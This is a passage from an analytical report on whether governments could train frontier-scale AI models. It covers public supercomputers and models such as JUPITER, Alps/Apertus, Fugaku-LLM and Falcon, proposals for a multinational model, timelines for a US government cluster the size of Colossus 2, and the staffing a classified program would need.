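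No single project gets the whole machine for that long. Nvidia counted 18 German and 15 other European teams among JUPITER's first users. The EU has also set up 19 "AI factories", which offer start-ups and researchers data, advice and computing time, mostly on EuroHPC machines. Their fast-track scheme grants companies up to 50,000 chip-hours. Europe's largest public training run used about 120 times that.

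### Alps and Apertus

That run took place in Switzerland. In September 2025 the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a smaller version with 8 billion. As Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus*, the larger model learned from 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the training took:

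6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The main training run on the Alps supercomputer used about one-eightieth as much compute as Grok 4's. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run took roughly three months and over 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips at a time. It achieved just under 30 per cent of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that 6 million chip-hours would have delivered at full speed and 16-bit precision.

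That is within the normal range for a commercial lab. Alps uses the same Slingshot-11 network as El Capitan and Frontier, so those two US machines might also train a large model more efficiently than their design suggests.

Reaching that level took a lot of repair work, because Alps also serves climate researchers, physicists and others. Early runs were slow and often crashed. One cause was a Linux fault that programmers had fixed in 2022 but that remained in the newest version approved for Alps. Another was network software that sent urgent control messages at ordinary priority. Other users' jobs also slowed the disks that held the training data, until engineers moved the data to faster storage.

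The project also risked disrupting the centre's other users. To check whether websites allowed AI training, the team sent so many requests that internet providers' systems flagged a possible attack. If providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research would have lost access to outside services.

Apertus would have had far less training compute than frontier models even if it had not shared the supercomputer. All 10,752 chips could have supplied about four times the compute Apertus used over the same three months, but Grok 4's training run used about 20 times as much as that.

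Apertus came close to the best results on multilingual tests among fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues. But it remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. In the same article, one user, Federico Magnolfi, whose company builds products on Apertus, estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The compute formula gives a longer lag, about 33 months, which is consistent with followers gaining from methods others have already published.

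The project has since improved the model, but it still trails OpenAI's. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can process images and audio and work through problems step by step. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the team trained the existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens. Liip (2026), a Zurich digital agency, compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Apertus's match rate, Liip's measure of quality, rose from 40 to 59 per cent between versions, while the OpenAI system's rose from 70 to 87 per cent.

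Apertus has done better at the work its developers intended it for. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. A Singaporean project adapted it for Southeast Asian languages, partly because researchers can inspect what went into it. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026).

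### Europe's next machines

Other European public models used less compute. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM on France's Jean Zay supercomputer in 2022. It had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 from two years earlier. Spain's ALIA-40B, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has 40 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

The EU's main plan for larger machines is a set of "gigafactories", data centres intended for training the most advanced models. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven, at a total cost of €30 billion. The hoped-for public share, including money from member states, is just over €10 billion, with private investors supplying the rest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion is committed so far, according to Stan's *Europe opens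 bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid to catch up* (2026).

At recent exchange rates, €30 billion is about $35 billion, almost exactly the capital cost of Colossus 2, but Europe would divide it among seven sites. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, each site would have around 155,000 H100-equivalents and could repeat Grok 4's training run in two and a half to five months, depending on numerical precision. The European Commission wants the sites to be operational by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), when Grok 4 will be three years old.

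### The United Kingdom and Japan

British policy on public computing has changed direction repeatedly. In August 2024 a new government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived the project in June 2025 with £750 million. In its Compute Roadmap, published the following month, the government promised to expand the national AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers, 20-fold to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030.

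The UK government rates Isambard-AI at 21 AI exaflops, but that rating assumes the chips can skip half of the numbers in a calculation, which most training runs don't do. Twenty times Isambard-AI's computing power is about 110,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

Isambard-AI serves many research groups, including the government's AI Security Institute. The best-known language model developed on the machine is a Welsh-language system by the UK-LLM project, which adapted Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models. The system can reason in Welsh, but it provides little evidence of whether Britain could pre-train a large model.

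Researchers in Japan trained a language model on Fugaku, a supercomputer with no AI accelerators. Fugaku has about 159,000 general-purpose processors, which Fujitsu designed for simulation. A group from universities, RIKEN and several companies rewrote standard training software for these processors and ran it on 13,824 of them. In May 2024 the group released Fugaku-LLM, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 380 billion tokens. It had the best average score on a Japanese conversation test among open models that Japanese developers had trained on their own data. A month earlier, Meta had released a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 40 times as much data.

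ABCI 3.0 is much better suited to this work because it uses Nvidia H200 chips. But researchers made the Swallow models, the best-known series from the ABCI machines, by training Meta's Llama further on Japanese text.

The National Institute of Informatics trained Japan's largest publicly funded model, LLM-jp-3 172B, on rented cloud computers. The economy ministry paid part of the computing cost through GENIAC, a program that supports AI developers. The model has 172 billion parameters and was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. It was released in December 2024 and outperformed GPT-3.5 on the institute's Japanese tests, two years after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with a version of GPT-3.5. DeepSeek released V3, a much stronger model, in the same week as LLM-jp-3 172B.

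RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia plan to open Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, around 2030. Its target of over 600 exaflops at 8-bit precision assumes that the chips skip half the numbers in a calculation. Counted the same way, that is equivalent to roughly 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Press reports in December 2025 described a separate plan for the state to pay a new company, led by SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks, about ¥1 trillion over five years to train a Japanese model with a trillion parameters.

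### The Gulf

No other government outside the United States and China has since come as close to the frontier, measured by compute, as Abu Dhabi did in 2023. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. The model led the main public ranking of open models when it was released that September, and its developers placed its performance between that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The institute had rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon, equivalent to about 1,300 H100s.

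The institute then turned to smaller models. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, released in May 2025, had 34 billion. These models are cheap to run, and many people can use them on their own hardware.

Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has taken over the larger projects. Its K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2, from China's Moonshot. The university based the first K2 Think, released in September 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Three months later it released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. In the university's tests, K2-V2 approached the performance of Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had released in April 2025.

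Much larger machines are planned, but they depend on American companies and permission from the US government. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia is to supply the chips. The announced plan gives the Emirati government no right to the weights of OpenAI's models.

Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, develops an Arabic model called ALLaM, which had 34 billion parameters when it began powering the company's chatbot in August 2025. Humain has announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each of Humain and G42. Each company's allocation equals roughly 90,000 H100s, nearly four times JUPITER's capacity. That would be enough for a serious training run, but the US government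 could refuse the next licence. Gulf governments can afford a frontier-scale cluster more easily than most, so chip supply is a bigger obstacle than money.

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five company-led teams to compete in building domestic models, with the state contributing chips and data. The goal was to reach 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams, including one led by the internet company Naver, whose model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Independence matters more in this contest than in most state programs, but the companies still hold the expertise.

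### Why the models stay small

The next table compares each model with the largest company training run known by its release date. The company runs are Google's PaLM, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Grok 4, and most of the figures for them are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest company run, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6 |
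| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 6 |
| Fugaku-LLM | May 2024 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 23 |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 80 |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 100 |

China's PengCheng Mind used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, similar to the larger models in this section. State-funded developers can now do training runs of this size but have mostly not done larger ones.

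A lack of compute only partly explains this. At 16-bit precision, all of JUPITER could deliver in 100 days eight times the compute used to train Apertus, and Alps could have supplied four times the compute Apertus used during its original three months of training. But compute would soon become the limit. A run eight times the size of Apertus's would still be only one-tenth the size of Grok 4's.

Slow purchasing makes this worse. Public centres buy one large machine and use it for years, while the companies add new chips continually. EuroHPC signed the contract for JUPITER in October 2023 and opened the machine almost two years later, when Nvidia had already replaced the type of chip it uses. Japan will have waited about nine years between Fugaku and its successor.

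The evidence about staffing is harder to interpret. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, while the leading labs employ thousands. The team solved difficult problems and tested its design on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it made training 30 to 40 per cent more efficient. More researchers could have run more experiments, but only with more chips. The team also used an Alibaba model to help filter its later training data, so even this unusually independent project relied on a company's work.

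The runs have not grown, probably mostly because of what the models are for. About 40 per cent of the data for Apertus is in languages other than English. The team left out websites that had objected to AI training, even where older copies of their pages were available. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus, told Ibrahim that giving up such data affects performance. These choices make sense for a public translation service, but a lab trying to build the most capable model would make different ones.

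These projects therefore probably understate what a determined government could do. A classified program could take over a whole machine, ignore requests to exclude data from training, and concentrate on English and code. Even then, with the machines in the first table, it would be more than a year behind the frontier.

### The proposal for a joint model

The most developed proposal for closing the gap is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It argues that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little scale, should build frontier models together. The cost of training a model, unlike the cost of running it, does not rise with the number of users, so countries that split the training cost can afford a larger model than any of them could alone. They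 would also pool data and researchers in an organisation modelled partly on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

The memo puts the AI compute of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. All three totals are far too low because the dataset covers only some of the world's clusters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had more than the US figure at the end of that year. The ratio of about 14 to one between the United States and the rest of the G7 is more informative, though uneven coverage could distort it too.

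Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. This definition is generous because it includes a French researcher who has spent 20 years in California and may not want to leave. Citation counts also favor researchers with long academic careers, who may have no experience training very large models.

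The memo's cost projections are already out of date. They put the hardware for the leading cluster at $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The hardware at Colossus 2 had already cost about $29 billion by August 2026, if hardware accounts for 80 per cent of the site's capital cost, though the site may hold more than one cluster. Public construction is also behind the memo's schedule, which had gigafactories in 2027 and the French supercomputer Alice Recoque in 2026. The gigafactories are now due in mid-2028, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 for Alice Recoque.

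The main objection to joint development is that governments will not commit enough for it to work. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of this, $275 billion to $300 billion would pay for 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them. He also allows about $65 billion for staff and $80 billion to keep the support of voters and local communities. He calls these figures rough guesses, but the largest is plausible, since 3 million GB200 chips would cost about $245 billion at Colossus 2's price. The full budget for Europe's gigafactories is about 7 per cent of his total.

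Leicht considers a cheaper version pointless. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a model that trails them will not make up for the loss. If it keeps selling access, countries can buy something better than they could build. Abecassis and colleagues accept that only a model competitive with the frontier would make member countries less vulnerable. But they argue that even a project that fell short would attract researchers, produce good datasets and infrastructure, and help governments use AI in public services. They and Leicht differ mainly over whether these by-products would justify the attempt. A weaker model can be very useful for tasks such as translating documents, but it may be much less useful for defending against cyberattacks by a stronger one.

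Neither side has a way to avoid depending on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to these chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold equipment that American chipmakers need, such as lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. He calls this a highly risky bet, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a project that Washington opposed.

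## How long would a government need to build a frontier-scale training cluster?

By late November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts. At August's cost per unit of compute, a copy would cost about $47 billion. The US government could probably finish one in a little over two years with emergency powers and an experienced commercial builder, but it would need more than five years through its normal budget and purchasing process.

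### Commercial and government builds

xAI set the speed record with Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work began on 24 April 2024 in a former Electrolux factory, and 100,000 H100-equivalents were running by 2 September, 131 days later. The company did not have to put up a building. It must also have secured its chips in advance, since making one takes longer than four months. CNBC reported that June that Elon Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI 12,000 chips that Tesla had reserved.

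| Project | Start | First large-scale use | Time | H100-equivalents at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Site work, April 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months | 100,000 |
| Colossus 2 | Land clearing, February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months | 278,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Land clearing, May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 127,000 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Announcement, October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months | 10,000 |
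| El Capitan, Livermore | Contract, August 2019 | November 2024 | 63 months | 44,000 |
| Solstice, Argonne | Announcement, October 2025 | Not yet open | Over 13 months | – |

The table somewhat understates how long the companies took, because it counts from the first visible work on the site, often long after the decision to build. Abilene also had a head start on power, with a 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022. The El Capitan figure overstates how long a government would need, because AMD had not yet designed the chip when Livermore signed the contract. A program that bought existing chips would avoid that wait.

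Solstice is a better comparison, since it would have about as many chips as the first stage of Colossus 2. The Department of Energy announced Solstice and the smaller Equinox in October 2025, and said construction for Equinox would begin immediately. Eight months later, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages", although Equinox was going into an existing building. xAI took about eight months to go from clearing land to running 110,000 GB200 chips.

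Large sites take much longer to fill with chips than to open. Colossus 2 reached 1.11 million H100-equivalents after almost 16 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that Abilene took 29 months to reach 1.02 million. Even the fastest builders can fall behind forecasts. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt about nine months after work began. By Epoch AI's figures, it took 13 to 16 months.

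### The steps and what they take

The next table gives rough durations for a US government project the size of Colossus 2. These estimates are based on the builds above and the evidence that follows. The figures for accreditation and testing are the least certain.

| Step | Fast | Slow | Overlap with other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and money | 2 months | 14 months | Large contracts have to wait for it |
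| Site, permits and contracts | 1 month | 16 months | Planning can start before the money arrives |
| Power | 8 months for the first 200 megawatts | 2 to 7 years | Runs alongside building |
| Buildings, cooling and network | 8 months for the first stage, 21 for all | 16 months for the first stage, 29 for all | Runs alongside power and chip production |
| Chips | 6 to 9 months | A year or more | Can start as soon as there is money |
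| Secure accreditation and final tests | 3 months after completion | 8 months after completion | Most checks can take place during building |

Congress can approve money quickly in a crisis. In March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief act of about $2 trillion within weeks. The Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure, a more typical case, was still unfunded in early December. A program that entered the next regular budget could receive funds around the start of 2028, if lawmakers agreed.

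**Site, permits and contracts.** Livermore and its partner laboratories invited bids for their new supercomputers in April 2018, 16 months before the El Capitan contract. Military construction can be even slower because Congress normally authorises large projects one by one and gives the armed forces five years to commit the money. Companies face local politics instead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, and opposition to a site in Michigan.

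The wait for electricity usually determines how long a company takes to build a training cluster. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. The most efficient gas turbines also had lead times of up to seven years. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, therefore bought turbines derived from aircraft engines. It ordered ten in December 2024 and had five in place by the following September. The plant looked complete in satellite images by March 2026, 15 months after the order.

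xAI found other ways to save time. At Colossus 1 it built its own substation in 97 days, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, compared with 12 to 18 months for the local utility. For Colossus 2 it put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let them run for up to 12 months without a full permit, as The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* explains. By the time the state approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, 27 temporary ones were already running.

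Drawing power from the grid can be faster than building a private power plant. Amazon's grid-powered site at New Carlisle, Indiana, passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Crusoe's Abilene site had about a fifth as much. Crusoe's approach also cost more, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with a typical $9 billion to $11 billion for a building without its own plant. A government would do best to choose a site that already has spare power, even if it has few other advantages.

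Builders can put up one data hall while they install equipment in another. At Abilene, thousands of people worked around the clock and finished the first two buildings about 12 months after the structures began to rise, the fastest time Cleanview had measured. Later buildings fell behind schedule. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that Epoch moved its expected opening date for the last two from July to November 2026.

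Epoch AI estimates a data center's opening date by allowing 150 days after the roof is complete for interior work, racks and network connections. Oracle delivered the first racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the three months to late September were enough to install about 50,000 chips.

**Chips.** Even with no queue, the chips for a copy of Colossus 2 would probably take six to nine months to arrive. The order would be for about 583,000 GB200 chips, each containing two large pieces of silicon. Factories print these pieces on discs called wafers, which hold about 60 each, so the order would take around 19,000 wafers before allowing for defects. It would also take 4.7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Printing the circuits takes three to four months, and the memory can take six months or more to make. Another factory then joins the silicon and memory in one package.

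The order backlog for chips can add much more time. In 2023 buyers waited up to 11 months for H100s, and large customers now reserve supply well in advance. A government without priority would wait behind companies that had already paid deposits. If it had priority, chips should not delay the project much, because suppliers could make them while builders prepared the data halls.

A classified site needs security approval for the building and separate approval for the computer system inside. US rules require a security plan before work starts on a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). They also restrict who may build it, which would make it harder to recruit a round-the-clock workforce like Abilene's. Inspectors can do much of their work during construction. Adding protection to a finished commercial hall is harder than building it in from the start, because walls, cables and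 equipment may have to be removed.

No government is known to have accredited a site close to this size. The best-known American precedent is the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, which has about 65 megawatts of capacity, a nineteenth of Colossus 2's. Workers broke ground in January 2011 and finished in 2014, about a year late. The delay came from repeated electrical failures that destroyed equipment, rather than from security rules.

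The nuclear weapons laboratories shorten the wait by testing machines before moving them to classified networks. Los Alamos unveiled Venado in April 2024, let scientists use it for open research, and moved it to a classified network in 2025. Livermore did much the same with El Capitan. A large training program could also start on public data before accreditation was complete, although this would expose the work to more people.

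Engineers have to test a new cluster for weak chips, bad cables and software faults before a long run can succeed. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Berg and Ho add that developers need trial runs at intermediate sizes before they risk a much larger one, and that these take time however many chips are available. A government could start the trials on the first finished hall.

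Under ordinary procedures, the first two steps alone would take two and a half years. xAI built Colossus 2 to its present size in less time.

### What a state can speed up

The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. A company that receives a priority order generally has to accept it, fill it before ordinary orders and pass the priority on to its suppliers. The act also protects the company from damages if complying makes it break other contracts. Berg and Ho point out that the government invoked the act over 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress has to renew the act's main powers periodically.

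Priority orders could cover transformers, cooling equipment, Nvidia's chips and GE Vernova's turbines. They do not bind the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, or the factories of Korean memory makers. But the government would not need to compel those firms if Nvidia gave it chips already on their way to other customers.

The effect on other buyers would depend on the size of the order. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. A copy of Colossus 2 would take 7 per cent of that total, which the industry could absorb. But any company that had to wait for its chips would be seriously set back, since the order would equal all the chips at Abilene and more than half of those at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Diverting those chips would narrow the government's lag by speeding up its own cluster and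 slowing down the leaders.

Turbines would be a harder case. According to Cleanview, the top three makers of the most efficient gas turbines have said they don't plan to expand production much, so a government that got one for a secret cluster would probably be taking it from a utility or another company that was expecting it. The same applies to transformers.

Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953, so the government could not use the act to requisition electricity from nearby plants, contrary to what Berg and Ho suggest. The Federal Power Act does let the energy secretary order plants to run and utilities to connect lines in an emergency. The Department of Energy used it in 2025 to keep old coal plants open. The federal government also owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, one of the country's largest electricity producers, whose territory includes both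 Memphis and Oak Ridge.

A federal project on federal land can generally override local zoning, so a ban like Lordstown's would not stop it. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, Oak Ridge, Paducah, Savannah River and Idaho National Laboratory, for private data centres and power plants. The president can exempt federal facilities from many air pollution rules for a year at a time. After declaring a national emergency that requires the armed forces, he can also authorise military construction that Congress has not approved, using money left over from other military projects. President Trump did this in 2019 for the border wall, which led to lawsuits.

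These powers would save the most time on permits, contracts and waiting in queues. They would do little to speed up pouring concrete, making chips or finding network faults. On military bases, the extra scrutiny in the House defence bill that Picon describes could cancel some of the time saved.

### How far the frontier moves in three years

If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, three years will multiply it by:

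2^(36/7) ≈ 35

A project that took three years to copy today's largest site would therefore open with about a thirty-fifth of the capacity of the largest site at that time. Every seven months of delay would halve its relative size, as would halving its budget.

The growth rate comes from only ten successive records since August 2024, held by five sites. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates to reflect its uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Over three years, the lower rate compounds to 12-fold growth and the higher to 133-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 2019 to 2025, shows a doubling every nine months, or 16-fold growth over three years.

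The lower figures seem more likely. A site 35 times the size of Colossus 2 would hold about 52 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The power capacity of the largest site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI, but even at that rate the largest site would reach about 15 gigawatts in three years. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects a jump, with Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

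A government could plan for the frontier of 2029 instead of copying the frontier of 2026. It would then need several times as much money and power at the start, and would have to guess what companies would be using for chips and cooling by then.

Copying today's frontier gets easier each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. With chips from late 2028, a cluster with the computing capacity of Colossus 2 would need only about 640 megawatts, not counting cooling.

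### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

The most ambitious public estimate of what the US government could do is Berg and Ho's, from July 2025. They calculated in two ways that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

The first estimate, based on the Apollo-scale budget discussed earlier, is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The second starts with Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and projected that companies would add about $230 billion worth a year, for a total of 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated the resulting training run at about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure lies between the two estimates.

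Using their own assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, the fleet would deliver:

(27 × 10^6) × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP

That is close to the headline. A run of 3 × 10^29 would take about 65 per cent utilisation, which is well above normal.

The 27 million chips are the fleet that American companies would have bought anyway, "largely consolidated into a single national AI project". The purchases in the first calculation would supply only about 17 million.

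The forecast of the US chip fleet may be too low. If three-quarters of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, the country already had about 15 million H100-equivalents two years before the forecast's target date.

The estimate of power has a more serious problem. Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts if they all stood in one place. They started from a server with eight H100s that uses 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and added 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads:

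27,000,000 × 1,275 × 1.1 ≈ 38 gigawatts

Newer chips do more computing per watt. To arrive at 7.4 gigawatts, the calculation must cut the total roughly in half for this reason, to about 18.5 gigawatts. It then appears to multiply by the 40 per cent utilisation rate:

18.5 × 0.4 = 7.4 gigawatts

This last step is a mistake, because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its normal power, as do its memory, network links and fans. In Epoch AI's own data centre figures, average consumption is 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, which would be 11 to 15 gigawatts here. The supply also has to cover peaks, when all the chips work hard at once, so a builder would need to plan for about 18.5 gigawatts.

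The higher figure is supported by Colossus 2, which needs about 845 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would use 23 gigawatts before cooling. A fleet that included 2027's more efficient chips would need somewhat less.

The correction changes one of Berg and Ho's conclusions. They argued that power would not delay a single giant site, partly because 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas plants would open in 2027. Those plants would cover less than half of the corrected need. The project would have to bring almost as much power to one place as the 99 AI data centres tracked by Epoch AI have in total, which is about 20.4 gigawatts including cooling. At Berg and Ho's own price for gas plants, this would cost an affordable $20 billion or so, but the turbines would not arrive by the end of 2027.

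A national project could avoid this by leaving the chips where they are and training across many sites, which already have power. This is why Berg and Ho treated the single site as the worst case. Their compute estimate can therefore still hold after the correction, but only if the government links the companies' data centres instead of building its own.

They also list reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier causes of a national project, could cut off the chip supply. A training run hundreds of times larger than any before it would also require a series of smaller trials first.

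### A timeline from December 2026

Both cases below assume that the US government decides in December 2026 to build a cluster of 1.475 million H100-equivalents for classified work. In the fast case, Congress provides the money within weeks, the government uses an existing building or a prepared federal site with power nearby, and a commercial builder works at the pace of Colossus 2. The government uses priority orders to secure the chips and turbines. In the slow case, the government funds the project through the regular budget and takes competitive bids, and the work then proceeds at the pace of Abilene.

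| Milestone | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | February 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Site work begins | March 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| First group of chips running | November 2027 | Late 2030 |
| All chips running | December 2028 | Late 2031 |
| Full site accredited and tested | March 2029 | Mid-2032 |

The slow case assumes the grid connection is ready in less than four years. If the government applied in early 2028 and had to wait seven years, the site would not have full power until 2035. The fast case could also take longer, since officials would be doing for the first time what xAI did with a team that had already built Colossus 1. Buying a half-finished commercial site would be quicker than either case and might take about a year.

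Epoch AI expects six sites worldwide, including one in Abu Dhabi, to have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents or more by January 2028. In the fast case, the government's cluster would open with about 7 per cent of the largest cluster's capacity if that capacity kept doubling every seven months, and about 15 per cent if growth slowed to 2.3-fold a year.

The government could start training a model before the whole site was finished. In the fast case, the first 278,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 25 per cent utilisation. That run would finish around February 2028 and use slightly more compute than the run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

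## Could a classified program get the people it needs?

A classified program would need perhaps a hundred or more people who have worked on very large training runs, and a bigger staff that it could train itself. The US government could easily afford their salaries, but its rules on pay, clearance and citizenship are a bigger obstacle than the cost, and many of the best candidates may not want the job.

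### How many people matter

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That includes sales, legal and support staff. If a third to a half of them work on the models, Anthropic has roughly 1,800 to 2,650 researchers and engineers. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to press reports. Epoch AI cautions that such headcounts appear only sporadically and can be months out of date.

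The labs trained earlier frontier models with far fewer people. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reports that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4. Anthropic began that year with 85.

In a podcast OpenAI published in April 2025, its staff said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people, but they thought five to ten could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch because much of the uncertainty was gone. A program that only reproduces existing models therefore needs far fewer people than one developing new frontier models.

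No lab publishes the number of people who have made the main decisions on its largest training runs or kept those runs going. A rough guess of 50 to 200 people at each of the five largest American developers gives a total of 250 to 1,000. A program that wanted 100 of them would have to recruit between 10 and 40 percent of the group.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) claims that nearly all leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That is roughly true of American labs but not of Chinese ones. DeepSeek's founder said he hired mainly recent graduates of Chinese universities, and the company released its V3 model about a year and a half after its founding. DeepSeek had a head start because its parent, a hedge fund, already ran large AI clusters. Still, its record suggests that a government could develop its own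 experts if it gave talented beginners enough chips and time.

### What the papers leave out

Much of what experienced staff know is tacit, learned by doing the work and hard to write down. Labs also keep a good deal of it secret.

Engineers gain some of their skill from failed runs. Meta published an unusually frank logbook in 2022 for its OPT-175B model, which it trained on 992 Nvidia chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers swapped out more than 100 servers. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and reduced the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Someone who has seen this happen several times can judge whether a strange reading will pass or ruin a month of work.

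During the GPT-4.5 training run, OpenAI's engineers investigated several faults that looked unrelated. Most of them came from one rare bug, which few of the team had suspected, in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source software that most labs use for training. Lockwood (2024) points out in *A critique of the call for public AI* that much of the industry's software is open source, so a government could use the same tools as the labs. But a small user might never trigger such a bug, or might not notice its effects.

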